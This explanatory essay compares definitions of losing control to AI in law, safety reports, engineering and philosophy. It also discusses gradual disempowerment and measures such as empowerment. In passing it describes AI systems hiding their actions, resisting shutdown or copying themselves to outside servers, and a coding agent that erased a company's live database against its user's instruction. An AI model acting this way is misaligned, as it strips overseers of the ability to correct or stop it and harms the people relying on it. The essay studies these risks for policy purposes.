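# Loss of control to AI and the loss of control that people and institutions suffer anyway

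## What "loss of control" means in engineering, law and AI safety

In writing on AI safety, loss of control usually means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The worry is about as old as computing. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert assessment of general-purpose AI for policymakers, traces it to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener. The phrase now appears in legislation, so its definition affects the companies that build AI. But people also lose control of cars, budgets, firms and their own habits, and did so long before computers existed. AI can contribute to these ordinary losses without any AI system escaping human control.

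Suppose a wholesaler of garden tools uses an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out tasks with little supervision, to order its stock. A manager withdraws the agent's permission to buy, but the orders keep going out because the agent has a second set of login details that nobody knew about. The firm has lost control of the agent in roughly the sense that most writers on AI safety mean.

The firm can also lose control of the task, which is to keep the right goods on the shelves. The agent may stop whenever it is told to and still fill the warehouse with snow shovels in May because the sales forecasts were bad. Or the firm can lose control of its own affairs. Say the agent orders well for ten years, and the firm lets go of its buyers, the only people who knew the suppliers. When the directors want to move into furniture, nobody at the firm can do it, and the company that rents out the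 agent has just doubled its price. The agent still keeps the shelves full and can still be switched off, but the directors don't dare to do that because they have no buyers to take over.

Each of these losses can occur without the others. For example, an agent that nobody can switch off might still order the right goods. It therefore helps to name the losses separately. The wholesaler with the stray login has suffered a loss of control of an AI system. An AI-induced loss of control is broader: a person, group or society loses control of something it cares about, and AI is a cause, whether or not any AI system gains control of anything. The snow shovels and the missing buyers are both examples. A general loss of control is any loss of the ability to steer, whatever its cause, such as a dock strike that empties the shelves. All of these losses are relative to a baseline, the degree of control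 the firm had before, so a wholesaler that always forecast badly has less to lose.

### Control in a thermostat

The other basic terms come from engineering, and a thermostat illustrates most of them. Someone sets it to 20 degrees, which is the goal. The thermostat is the controller, meaning the person, group or device that steers something towards a goal, and the room is the controlled process. The thermostat measures the temperature through a sensor, compares the reading with 20, switches the heater on or off, and measures again. This repeated cycle is a control loop, and the heater, the part that acts on the room, is an actuator. An open window is a disturbance, an event that pushes the room away from the goal. Because the thermostat controls only a heater, it can make up for a draught but not for a hot afternoon. It lacks requisite variety, which means having enough different responses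 to meet the disturbances that occur.

In its general sense, control is the ability to choose attainable goals and reliably achieve them by acting. A thermostat has at most the second part of this ability, since a person sets the temperature. If that person hires a caretaker to manage the heating, she becomes a principal, someone who delegates a task, and the caretaker becomes her agent. If the caretaker cares more about saving fuel than about her comfort, the agent's goals conflict with the principal's. This kind of conflict is called misalignment, including when the agent is an AI system.

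Safety engineers have built a theory of accidents, called STAMP, on these parts. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI. STAMP treats a plant, an airline or an agency as a control structure that has to stay within certain bounds, called safety constraints. When the system ends up outside them, its controllers have lost control. This can happen even when every part, including the AI, works exactly as its designers intended. An AI can be a controller, a controlled process or both. The wholesaler's agent is both, because it controls the stock and the manager controls the agent.

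### The same words in other industries

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the research organisation Apollo Research, looked at how other safety-critical industries use "loss of control" to see whether AI policy could borrow a definition. They found no single meaning. In aviation, it can mean that an aircraft departs from its intended flight path. With a drone, it can mean that the remote pilot can no longer command it, even if it is flying steadily. In a car, it means a skid, or more exactly a rotation about the vertical axis (yaw) that takes the car off the driver's intended path. The nuclear industry uses the phrase for a runaway chain reaction, such as the one at Chernobyl, and also for radioactive material that its licensed holder has lost. In cybersecurity it can refer to unauthorised access to personal data, and in pharmaceuticals to an infection that spreads beyond containment.

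This list contains at least two ideas. In a skid or a runaway reaction, the controller is still in place but the process no longer responds as it should. With leaked data or a missing radioactive source, something has left the custody of the people responsible for it, though it may be sitting still. Fears about AI involve both. A model that copies itself to an outside server resembles the missing source, while an agent that keeps working but ignores correction is closer to the skid.

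Stix and colleagues concluded that this variety limits what AI policy can take from other fields, and that no other sector has had to plan for a machine that itself causes the loss of control. That seems right about runaway agents, but it is a weaker objection to the STAMP view, under which a system is out of control once it leaves its safety constraints, whatever the cause. Still, Barrett and colleagues leave open whether their method would work for AI that is as capable as people or more so.

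### The official and legal definitions

The European Union's definition of loss of control covers risks from humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It appears in an appendix to the safety and security chapter of a code of practice for companies that make general-purpose AI, meaning models that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The chapter is available online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Independent experts drafted the Code, which came out in July 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explains that signing is voluntary and that a company can show it complies with the EU's AI Act by following the Code. Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

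How much the sentence covers depends on the words "reliably" and "or". If the failure of any one ability is enough, a model that doesn't reliably follow instructions is a case of loss of control, even if anyone can switch it off in a second. On this reading, people are losing control of AI systems now. Stix and colleagues read the sentence this way, and their example is a coding system that erased a company's live database after its user had told it to change nothing.

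The reading fits the sentence better than it fits the rest of the document. The Code deals with *systemic* risks, and an appendix lists their essential characteristics, which include a significant impact on the EU market and the potential to spread at scale. One erased database falls far short of both. The same appendix lists difficulty of reversal only as a contributing characteristic, so a loss of control under the Code need not be permanent.

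The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* defines loss of control much more strictly. It defines control as the ability to oversee an AI system and to adjust or halt it when it behaves in unwanted ways. In a loss-of-control scenario, one or more general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* words the last condition differently, requiring that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible".

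The change in wording affects the meaning. Whether there is a clear path depends partly on what people know, since a way back may exist that nobody has found. The newer wording also covers a case that the older one left doubtful, where the way back is obvious but ruinous, such as shutting down every data centre on a continent. Neither wording requires a disaster. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), the forerunner of both, explicitly stated that an irreversible loss of control is not necessarily catastrophic. An example would be a program that copies itself around the internet forever and does little else.

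The newest of these international assessments, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), warns of losing control of "one or more AI agents" but does not define loss of control. The panel has 40 scientists and experts, and its first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026). It says the risk grows as people give AI systems more freedom to act, and that present methods of oversight work poorly on a model that hides its goals or recognises that it is being tested. It also notes that nobody has yet turned human oversight into a measurable requirement. This makes all the definitions here hard to apply, because they depend on people's ability to oversee a system.

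American texts are more varied. Stix and colleagues quote an emergency-preparedness report from the research organisation RAND that defines loss of control as a situation in which human oversight "fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and perhaps catastrophic results. California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in 2025, does not define the phrase, but it lists loss of control that causes death or bodily injury among the "critical safety incidents" that developers of the most advanced models must report.

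The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would have the Department of Energy assess how likely loss-of-control scenarios are. Under its definition, an AI system is out of control if it acts against its instructions, departs from its operators' rules, changes its safety limits without permission, works outside its intended scope, pursues unintended goals, subverts oversight or shutdown, or "otherwise behaves in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity". It is unclear whether the harm to humanity is a condition of every item or only the last. The natural reading is that it applies only to the last, which makes the definition extremely wide.

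| Text | Who loses control | Control of what | Must the loss be hard to undo? | Does it cover people who merely stop overseeing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Humans | A general-purpose model | No | Only once they have lost the ability to step in |
| *International AI Safety Report*, 2025 | Everyone | One or more general-purpose AI systems | Yes, no clear path back | Yes, as "passive" loss |
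| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Everyone | One or more general-purpose AI systems | Yes, extremely costly or impossible | No, a footnote excludes them |
| United Nations panel, 2026 | Unspecified | One or more AI agents | Unspecified | Unspecified |
| RAND | Human overseers | An autonomous general-purpose AI | No | Arguably, if harm follows |
| California SB 53 | Unspecified | One of the most advanced models | No, but someone must die or suffer injury | Unspecified |
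| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Designers and operators | An AI system | No | No, only the system's behaviour counts |

Every row describes losing control of an AI system. None of the texts covers the wholesaler's loss of control over its stock or its future.

### Active and passive loss

The last column of the table depends on the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*'s distinction between active and passive loss of control. In an active loss, an AI system behaves in ways that undermine human control, for instance by concealing what it is doing or making itself hard to shut down. In a passive loss, people hand important decisions to AI systems and stop meaningfully supervising them. The decisions may be too fast or opaque to check, or people may simply trust them. Competition also discourages supervision, since a company that checks everything may fall behind one that doesn't.

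There is decent evidence that people can keep the power to intervene and fail to use it. Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and discount whatever contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on a labelling task with suggestions from an AI system, some of them wrong. Participants were less likely to correct the errors when doing so took extra effort, or when they already thought well of AI. Nothing in the experiment resisted their corrections, though failing to correct labels is a long way from a society that has stopped supervising its machines.

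Whether that failure is a loss of control depends on whether control is an ability or an activity. The EU Code refers to an ability, so a bored supervisor with a working off switch still has control. But after some years without practice, the supervisor may no longer know when to use the switch, and the Code's wording would then begin to apply. The Code partly accounts for this by listing the level of human oversight among the sources of systemic risk. Under the RAND wording, control depends on whether oversight in fact constrains the system, so the bored supervisor may have lost control already.

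The 2026 edition, the most recent, uses "loss of control" only for active loss and covers part of passive loss under a separate heading, risks to human autonomy. Separating them is sensible because the remedies differ. For example, testing a model for deceptive behaviour reveals little about whether staff are paying attention. But a reader who looks up "loss of control" in this edition will find only active loss.

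### Degrees of severity

The definitions also differ on whether anyone has to get hurt. In hazard analysis, losing control is a hazard, a state that can lead to harm, and the harm is a separate event. Barrett and colleagues report a rival view that losing control of an AI system is itself a psychological harm, whatever its consequences. SB 53's definition requires a casualty.

Stix and colleagues tried to get past such disputes by grading cases instead of setting a single cutoff. They searched 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies for detailed explanations of how an AI system could bring about some outcome. Forty of these scenarios met at least one of the definitions in the EU Code, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* and the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities. Only 12 were concrete enough for the researchers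 to estimate the cost of the damage.

They graded the 12 on severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which means both stopping the AI system from doing more and halting any process it has already started. They compare this to stopping a row of falling dominoes partway. Persistence doesn't measure whether the damage can be undone, so if an AI system erased a database in one second, with no backup, the event would rank low on persistence even though the data was permanently lost.

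They derive three degrees of loss of control from this. A *deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. A *bounded* loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost. A *strict* loss of control is as severe and permanent as an event can be, and their example is human extinction. They draw the line between deviation and bounded loss at about $1.4 billion of damage. This is the inflation-adjusted value of a 2011 US government threshold of $1 billion for counting a cyberattack on data as a national-level event.

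As a vocabulary this is useful, since it lets people discuss an erased database and the end of humanity without pretending that they are the same sort of event. The measurements behind it are thinner than the graph suggests. Lacking separate data on persistence, the researchers used a single estimate of economic cost for both axes, as they acknowledge, so each scenario has the same score twice. The score is logarithmic:

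score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

On this scale, $1.4 billion scores 62 and $550 trillion scores 100. Four of the 12 scenarios from the literature are extinctions, and the least expensive scenario costs $30 billion, which scores about 71. None of the 12 is therefore a deviation, the category that would include nearly everything that has gone wrong with AI so far.

### Two test cases

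A retailer instructs its chatbot never to promise a refund above €100. One evening the chatbot promises a customer €400. An employee notices the next morning, rewrites the instruction and pays the customer the €400.

Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, on its natural reading, this is a loss of control because the system departed from a rule its operator had set. It also counts under the EU Code if "reliably direct" stands on its own, but not if the risk has to matter to the European market. Under RAND's wording, the oversight failed and the result was unintended, so the answer depends on whether a customer-service chatbot is autonomous enough to qualify. Both editions of the *International AI Safety Report* exclude it because the retailer had regained control by morning, and SB 53 excludes it because nobody was hurt. Stix and colleagues would class it as a very small deviation.

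Suppose that over thirty years firms replace nearly all their staff with AI systems, and governments come to rely on taxing those firms instead of wages. Every system does what its owner wants and stops when its owner tells it to. Most people end up with no work that anyone needs and little to bargain with when they want something changed. Some researchers call this kind of process gradual disempowerment.

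The bill that covered the chatbot doesn't cover this case, because no system has broken an instruction. SB 53 doesn't cover it either, and RAND's definition probably doesn't, because each AI remains under adequate constraint. The EU Code could be read either way. A government could order the models shut off, but food deliveries and hospitals might stop too, and it is unclear whether a government that can't accept those consequences still has the ability to shut the models off.

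The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* comes closest to covering this economy with its category of passive loss of control, but that category requires the systems to be outside *anyone's* control, and here their owners control them. The phrase "extremely costly" in the 2026 edition almost fits such an economy, but the footnote excludes it. Stix and colleagues leave human disempowerment out of their study because they find it too uncertain, yet they describe the upper boundary of their own scale as the point where humanity "loses control over its future in an absolute sense", which is close to where this economy is heading.

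Only the safety engineers' definition might cover both cases. The chatbot crossed a limit that the retailer had set, and if an economy ought to stay within certain bounds, such as most people being able to earn a living, then this one has left them, even though its machines do as they are told. But Barrett and colleagues developed their method for a simple loop, and they say they have not yet dealt with systems that have no single controller. A national economy is such a system, so anyone who claims that control of it has been lost would first have to establish who controlled it and what they were trying to achieve.

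## Why control has to be defined before its loss

Anyone who claims that a firm or a country has lost control needs a way to tell that it had control before and doesn't now. The official definitions concern only the control of AI systems, so they provide no way to tell whether a wholesaler with a warehouse full of the wrong stock has lost control.

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) worry that people who debate loss of control to AI may be trying to solve an undefined problem. Showing that control has been lost requires a test for having it, and the existing tests belong to particular fields. In a military definition they quote, control is a commander's authority over part of the activities of subordinate organisations. In a management textbook, it is the process by which managers make sure that the people they supervise carry out the intended strategy.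 Control engineers try to manipulate a machine's input to get the output they want.

These definitions don't apply well outside the fields they come from. A schoolteacher can control a class without turning a dial, and a commander can't control a reactor by giving it orders. Chin and colleagues' own example is a petrochemical plant and a national economy, which they think differ too much for one field's test to work for both. People now use AI in all these settings, so Chin and colleagues conclude that a general account of control has to come before any account of its loss.

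Some social theorists would object that there is nothing general to describe. Watson and Brezovec (2025), whom Chin and colleagues discuss, hold that outsiders can only "perturb" a social system, not command it, and that controlling politics or public debate is a fantasy. If so, nobody can lose control of these things either. Chin and colleagues reply that the critics' own alternatives, such as watching how a system operates and shaping its conditions, are already close to control. A delivery company steers its drivers in much this way, through bonuses and rules. The reply is convincing only where the shaping produces the intended results. A government that adjusts economic conditions but can't steer the outcome is perturbing its economy, as the critics say.

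### Setting goals and achieving them

Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. A goal is a desired state of the world or a set of such states. Keeping an office within two degrees of 20 is a single goal, although many temperatures satisfy it. The definition starts from what people want to achieve, and power over other things matters only as a means to that. In their example, a farmer who has a great harvest but can't cook will still go hungry.

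In the definition, "plausibly attainable" excludes goals such as travelling faster than light. Which goals qualify depends on the person and the period, since a moon landing was hopeless for most of history but realistic by the middle of the twentieth century. "Reliably" excludes success by luck. Chin and colleagues leave the threshold for reliability to whoever sets the goal. An engineer may require a machine to run 95 per cent of the time, while a traveller may only mean to arrive unless something extraordinary happens. The clause about foregone conclusions excludes whatever would happen without any action.

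They also distinguish between an entity, which sets a goal, and the system it uses to achieve that goal. An entity can be a person, a company, a research community or, if its behaviour is sufficiently goal-directed, an AI. A thermostat sets no goals, so it is only part of a system. Entities and systems can overlap. When the United States set the goal of putting a man on the moon, the system was the Apollo programme, which needed up to 400,000 workers and included parts of the government that had set the goal.

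A group can have a goal that nobody has stated. On this account, mathematicians collectively have the goal of discovering mathematical truths, though they never agreed on it formally, and an observer can infer the goal from what they do. Chin and colleagues admit that such attributions are rather subjective, but they understate the problem. If an observer infers a group's goals from whatever the group reliably brings about, the group will always seem to be in control. An economy that reliably made its citizens poorer would seem to have that as its goal and to be achieving it. A claim that a group has lost control therefore needs evidence of the goal from a source other than the outcome, such as a law, a manifesto or what people say they want.

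An entity is in control, they argue, when it meets four conditions:

1. It can set goals and change them when circumstances change.
2. Its system has a working control loop.
3. The system has requisite variety.
4. The goals of the system's parts, including the people in it, are sufficiently aligned with the goals of the whole.

The fourth condition requires goals to agree only where they affect each other. A delivery company needs its drivers to want to reach the right address on time. It doesn't need them to care about its market share, and it doesn't matter to the company whether they learn the guitar at weekends.

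Failures of these conditions are hard to count separately. Chin and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which was lost in 1986 when a rubber seal failed on a cold morning and let hot gas escape. One could say that the seal lacked the capacity to cope with the cold, or that somebody would have fixed the seal if NASA's goal of flying 24 missions a year had not conflicted with its goal of flying safely. Both descriptions are true, so the conditions work better as a checklist than as a way to sort accidents into four categories.

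### Who lost control, of which goal and at what level

Chin and colleagues compress the second half of their definition into a function with two inputs, a goal *g* and a system *s*:

f(g, s) = yes or no

A system is in control if the goal is plausible and the system has a high chance of achieving it. Control doesn't guarantee success. An airline with sound aircraft and good crews can be in control of its timetable and still cancel a flight because of a volcano.

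An entity is in control *of a particular goal* if at least one system available to it gives a yes. This yields a simple test for loss:

before: f(g, s) = yes for at least one available s

after: f(g, s) = no for every available s

The wholesaler, whose goal is to keep the right goods on the shelves, might at first be able to do this with either its human buyers or its AI agent. If it lets the buyers go, it still has control of that goal, because the function returns yes for the agent. But it now has one adequate system instead of two, so a single failure is enough for it to lose control. The function alone doesn't capture this difference, although a sensible director would notice it.

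Chin and colleagues also use the function to define being *in control* generally, which requires the function to return yes for every pair of goal and system that the entity actually chooses. Taken literally, this is too strict, since a single unrealistic New Year's resolution would mean that a person isn't in control. It is also too lenient, because an entity that never chooses anything would pass. The separate requirement that the entity can set goals has to exclude that case, because the function can't.

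The function helps to explain why a bare claim that "control was lost" is incomplete. The claim specifies neither a goal, which is the function's first input, nor an entity. The entity matters because a minister and a voter have different systems available to them. If a driver steals a truckload of parcels and gets away with it, the same theft leaves the driver in control but not the company.

The level at which control is lost matters because goals serve other goals. Chin and colleagues distinguish operational goals, which concern routine steps, from the tactical goals that those steps support and the strategic goals above them. At the top are ideals, the values and long-range visions that give an entity its reasons. Control can fail at one level and survive at the next. The iceberg ruptured five of the Titanic's watertight compartments. If it had ruptured only four, they note, the crew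 would have lost control of those compartments but probably still reached New York. The losses also differed from person to person. Some survivors lost their luggage and arrived late, but they kept control of the goals of staying alive and reaching America.

Answering the same questions about the retailer's chatbot shows that the loss of control was limited. For one evening, the retailer lost control of an operational goal, which was never to promise a refund above €100. Nothing suggests that it lost control of its prices or its solvency. Nobody can check the claim that "humans are losing control to AI" until the same questions are answered for it, and whether the claim is true will depend on how they are answered.

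### Measuring control by the range of possible states

Rival definitions put less weight on the goals people have and more on what they could bring about. In *Elbow Room* (1984), a book on free will, the philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that A controls B if A can drive B into whichever of its normal range of states A wants. In *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom* (2019), he uses remote control and ballistic trajectories to show that control differs from causation. Someone who throws a stone causes it to land but can't steer it after letting go, whereas the pilot of a model aeroplane can keep correcting its course.

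Dennett's definition still mentions what A wants. Others leave out wants and count states instead. *Control of complex networks requires both structure and dynamics* studies networks of variables that are either on or off, and measures how much control a few variables give by the fraction of the network's configurations that someone could reach by switching them. *Physical limits of inference* (2007) gives a much stricter definition, under which a device controls a quantity only if it can force either answer to every yes-or-no question about the quantity's value and can also correctly conclude which answer holds. It follows mathematically that no device can control itself. Hardly anyone has control of anything by that standard, which is a reason to prefer measures that allow for degrees of control.

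The best known of these is empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) quotes their description of it as "how much control or influence" an agent has, and gives their formula:

empowerment = max I(A; O)

A is the agent's sequence of actions and O is what it observes right after them. I(A; O) is their mutual information, the number of bits of information about the observation gained by knowing the actions. The maximum is over all the ways of choosing actions, so the formula gives the most that the agent's actions could affect what it observes. According to *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026), empowerment ranges from zero, if actions change nothing, to log₂ N bits, if the agent can pick freely among N distinguishable states.

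A passenger in a lift with eight floors and a button for each can choose among eight outcomes, so the passenger's empowerment is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If the top four buttons stop working, it falls to log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If the lift still runs but goes to a random floor whatever the passenger presses, empowerment is zero. It is also zero if the buttons work but the passenger can't tell where the lift has stopped, because the formula depends on what the agent observes. *Empowerment* (2013) therefore describes it as a combined measure of an agent's influence on the world and perception of the world.

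The measure is attractive for studying loss because it shows that the passenger lost exactly one bit when the upper buttons failed, even if we don't know where the passenger wanted to go. But a passenger who only travels between the street and the third floor has lost nothing they care about. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) notes that no goal appears in the formula, and expresses empowerment in units that allow a comparison with goals. It takes three bits to specify one of eight equally likely destinations, so a lift with two bits of empowerment can't serve passengers who may want any of the eight. This comparison requires someone to specify the possible goals first.

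Empowerment also measures opportunity more than skill. Suppose a lift serves two floors and an electrician has crossed the wires, so that each button sends it to the other floor. Empowerment is still a full bit, because anyone who knows about the wires can go to either floor, even though someone who keeps trusting the labels ends up on the wrong floor every time. The measure is designed to capture what a body and its surroundings make possible, not how well a particular controller uses it. But for a firm whose staff have forgotten how to run their own machines, what matters is how well the staff can control them.

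### Control as a rate of success

The philosopher Joshua Shepherd (2013), in *The contours of control*, observed that "no general account of control exists" even though theories of action and free will depend on one. He begins his own account with an example of luck, in which Frankie, a hopeless baseball player, shuts his eyes, swings as hard as he can and hits a home run. Frankie intended a home run, and his intention caused the swing that produced it, yet he didn't have much control, because he would have missed if the ball had come in an inch higher.

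Shepherd therefore measures control by how often someone would succeed across a large and well-chosen set of hypothetical circumstances in which they try. For Frankie, the ball might be a little faster or his muscles a little more tired. In Shepherd's other example, Bill throws darts at a bullseye in 100 different situations. He hits it 11 times and lands within five inches of it 82 times, so his control over hitting the bullseye is 0.11 and his control over getting within five inches is 0.82. Bill's control over his darts can't be given as a single figure, and Shepherd thinks that the idea of someone's total control has no precise meaning.

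The set of circumstances matters as much as the standard of success. A decent amateur may throw well with his own darts in his own pub and badly anywhere else. Shepherd calls control "wide" when it is measured across different outside conditions like these, and "hot" when the measurement includes motives that get in the way, such as a dieter's fondness for strong beer. The same account applies to goals as well as intentions, so we can compare the success rates of two people who have different plans for reaching the same goal.

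Chin and colleagues insist that control is not all or nothing, but their function *f* returns only yes or no, so a firm whose forecasts gradually get worse counts as in control until *f* switches to no. With a success rate, the loss of control is measured by how far the rate falls. Choosing which circumstances to include also exposes the wholesaler's weakness. After dismissing its buyers, it may stock its shelves as well as ever in ordinary weeks but not at all in a week when the agent is down. Whether it has lost control depends on whether such weeks belong in the set, which people can at least debate openly.

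### Sunrise, lottery, coma and prison

Each approach gives an answer to four awkward cases, with the range of states standing for Dennett's definition and empowerment together.

| Case | Chin and colleagues | Range of states | Shepherd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone wants the sun to rise, and it does | No control, a foregone conclusion | No control, zero bits | None, if achieving a goal means bringing it about |
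| Someone buys a ticket and wins the lottery | No control over winning | Almost none | Almost none |
| A patient is in a coma | No control, cannot set goals | Zero bits of empowerment | Unclear |
| A prisoner wants only what the cell allows | In control | Little control | High success rate |

Chin and colleagues count a goal as a foregone conclusion if people reliably achieve it through inaction. This clause handles the sunrise, which people don't control, but it causes trouble in similar cases. In a mild June, an office stays at 20 degrees with the heating off. Read strictly, the clause implies that the people in the office have no control of the temperature all month and regain it in October. The natural repair is to borrow from Shepherd and consider the cold days that might have come. People could have used the heating on those days, but they could have done nothing if the sun had failed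 to rise.

*Intentional action and knowledge-centered theories of control* (Carter and Shepherd, 2023) describes a common view among philosophers of action that control rules out accidental success. On this view, lottery winners don't control whether they win, because they win by accident. Measured in bits, buying a ticket with a one-in-14-million chance gives its owner less than a ten-millionth of a bit of influence over whether they win. But winning increases the winner's control, because they can now pursue many goals that were out of reach. Events that nobody controls can also reduce someone's control.

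A comatose patient's standing orders may keep paying the rent, so existing goals are still met, but the patient can't choose new ones. This case is the best reason to include setting goals in the definition of control. Dennett's formula fits this case poorly because a patient who wants nothing has no wants that could be frustrated. Shepherd's measure covers circumstances in which a person tries, and a comatose patient doesn't try. He suggests treating control over one's choices as control in the service of an intention to decide what to do, but the patient can't form that intention either. Chin and colleagues add that the patient has lost control without necessarily being harmed by the loss. A sleeping person can't set goals at that moment either, but an alarm clock can wake them, so it seems better to say that they have the ability and aren't using it.

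The prisoner is the serious problem for Chin and colleagues' account. He has a long sentence and has stopped wanting anything the cell doesn't provide. He wants to read, exercise and eat at noon, and he does all three every day. Their function returns yes for every goal he sets. On their account, the surest way to be in control is to want very little. Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), called such wants adaptive preferences, after the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster distinguished them from desires that a person reshapes deliberately, as a Stoic might, because the fox's wants change without his awareness in response to what he can't have.

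Under Chin and colleagues' definition, a prisoner's inability to leave prison doesn't count as a lack of control. The definition covers only attainable goals, and what is attainable depends on a person's position and resources, so it excludes the goal of leaving. Chin and colleagues could point out that control is an *ability* to set goals and so depends on more than the prisoner's present wishes, but their definition still limits that ability to attainable goals.

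Counting options seems to work better, but a count doesn't show which options matter. If the prisoner could once choose among 1,024 ways to spend an afternoon and now has four, he has gone from ten bits to two. A television with 1,024 channels would bring him back to ten bits without his leaving the cell. Philosophers don't generally equate having many options with self-government. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) notes that governing oneself doesn't guarantee more options later, or the opportunities one most wants.

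One possible test is who determines the prisoner's wants. *Group agents, moral competence and duty-bearers* separates positive control, the ability to form and update one's goals in the light of one's moral understanding, from negative control, which requires that nobody else can arbitrarily decide those goals. A prisoner whose warden has trained him to want nothing more lacks negative control. Dennett makes a similar point. He agrees with the writer Sam Harris that a puppet is free if it loves its strings, but holds that loving your strings involves protecting them from anyone who would make a puppet of you. These tests detect manipulation but miss the ordinary case in which the prisoner's wants adapt to his confinement without anyone intending it.

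The baseline solves part of the remaining problem. Before his arrest, the prisoner wanted to see his family and choose his job, and he could do both. Judged by those goals, he has lost a great deal of control, however content he is now. So a claim of loss should count the goals people held before the change, including any they gave up merely because they became unattainable. This doesn't help with someone born in the cell, who never had the wider goals. In that case we would have to appeal to what people generally have reason to want, which is a moral question that no measure of success can settle. The same difficulty arises for the economy in which AI systems do nearly all the work. If its citizens gradually stop wanting a say in how things run, they might be perfectly in control by Chin and colleagues' definition.

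### Whether a general definition is necessary

Aviation is a good reason to doubt that a general account of control has to come first. Investigators can describe an aircraft that departs from its intended flight path as out of control without a theory that also covers schools and economies. In the loss of Air France Flight 447, for example, ice crystals blocked the airspeed sensors, and the unreliable readings ultimately led to a complete loss of control of the aircraft.

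Chin and colleagues reply to the engineers that not everything is an engineered system. This explains why the aviation definition doesn't suit a parliament, but it doesn't show that parliaments and aircraft need the same definition. People could write a separate test for each setting in which they use AI. Medicine works somewhat like this, with tests for particular diseases but no agreed definition of health.

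Still, the aviation definition works because the industry has already settled the questions that Chin and colleagues want everyone to answer. The pilots are the ones in control, the goal is the intended flight path, and the level is that of a single flight. With AI, people often disagree about these questions. One company's model may help a hospital read scans, a bank approve loans and a teenager choose friends, and each has different things to lose. So the argument supports less than it concludes. It shows that a claim of loss needs a stated holder, a stated goal and some test of whether the holder has control, but the test can be local. The general definition is most useful where no local test exists, or where every local test shows no loss and something still seems to have gone wrong. The wholesaler that can switch off its agent but can't do without it is one example.

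The definition may also cover too much. Chin and colleagues count it as a loss of control when a tourist meets heavy traffic on the way to the airport, refuses to change the plan and misses the flight. Control requires only reliable success, so missing one train through bad luck wouldn't qualify. But a commuter who missed it most mornings because of an unreliable alarm clock would have lost control of getting to work on time. A broken thermostat also counts. A regulator who had to respond to every such loss would have little time for the serious ones, and the breadth of the Hawley–Blumenthal bill already causes a similar problem.

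Chin and colleagues accept that their definition is broad. In their view, losing control can be a disaster but needn't be, and nobody needs complete control at every level. The seriousness of a loss depends on whether it spreads upwards to goals that people care about more. A tourist who books a later flight loses an afternoon, but one who insists on travelling into a storm may lose much more. The definition therefore doesn't equate a missed flight with the fall of a government, which answers the charge that it is absurd.

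The general definition is less successful as a guide to policy. The level of a goal doesn't measure its importance or how many people a loss of control affects, and Chin and colleagues acknowledge that the level depends on who is looking. For example, hiring one driver is a routine operation for the company but may be a strategic decision for the driver. A law that requires companies to report incidents needs a threshold, such as the injury in California's SB 53 or the cost of damage that Stix and colleagues use, and the general definition doesn't contain one. An investigator trying to work out why a hospital or a ministry can no longer do its job has less need of a threshold. The definition helps the investigator by also covering small failures, which may be the only warning before a larger one.

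## Control of an industrial plant

Engineers developed much of control theory for machinery such as chemical plants. The owners of a plant decide what it should make, its sensors measure temperatures and pressures, and its valves respond in much the same way each time someone turns them. Under these conditions, people can work out in advance what a controller can achieve, and an investigator can sometimes identify, to within a few degrees, the temperature at which the plant went out of control.

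A plant's state is a set of numbers that is enough to predict what the plant will do next, given what people do to it. For a heated tank, the state might be the level and temperature of the liquid. The inputs are the things the controller can set, such as the opening of a valve. The measurements are the sensor readings, which often don't cover the full state.

A plant is *controllable* if its inputs can bring it from any state to any other in a finite time. It is *observable* if a record of its inputs and measurements over some period is enough to work out its state. It is *stable* if it stays near a resting point after a small push, and in the most convenient plants the state then returns to that point by itself. These properties are separate. For example, a broom balanced on a palm is controllable but unstable, and a parked lorry is stable even though a child pushing it has no control over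 it.

Near its normal operating point, a plant often follows a linear equation closely enough:

dx/dt = Ax + Bu

Here x is the list of n state variables, u is the list of inputs, and dx/dt is the rate at which the state changes. The matrix A describes what the plant does when nobody intervenes, and B describes how the inputs push it. In the 1960s the engineer Rudolf Kalman made controllability a matter of arithmetic. In the form that *2019 Linear System Lecture 3* (2019) gives, the plant is controllable exactly when

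rank [B  AB  A²B  …  Aⁿ⁻¹B] = n

The columns of B are the directions in which the inputs push the state directly, and the later columns are the directions in which the plant's own behaviour then carries those pushes. The rank is the number of independent directions, and a plant with n state variables needs n of them to be controllable. If the measurements are y = Cx, a matching rank test on C, CA and so on up to CAⁿ⁻¹ shows whether the plant is observable.

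### Two tanks and one valve

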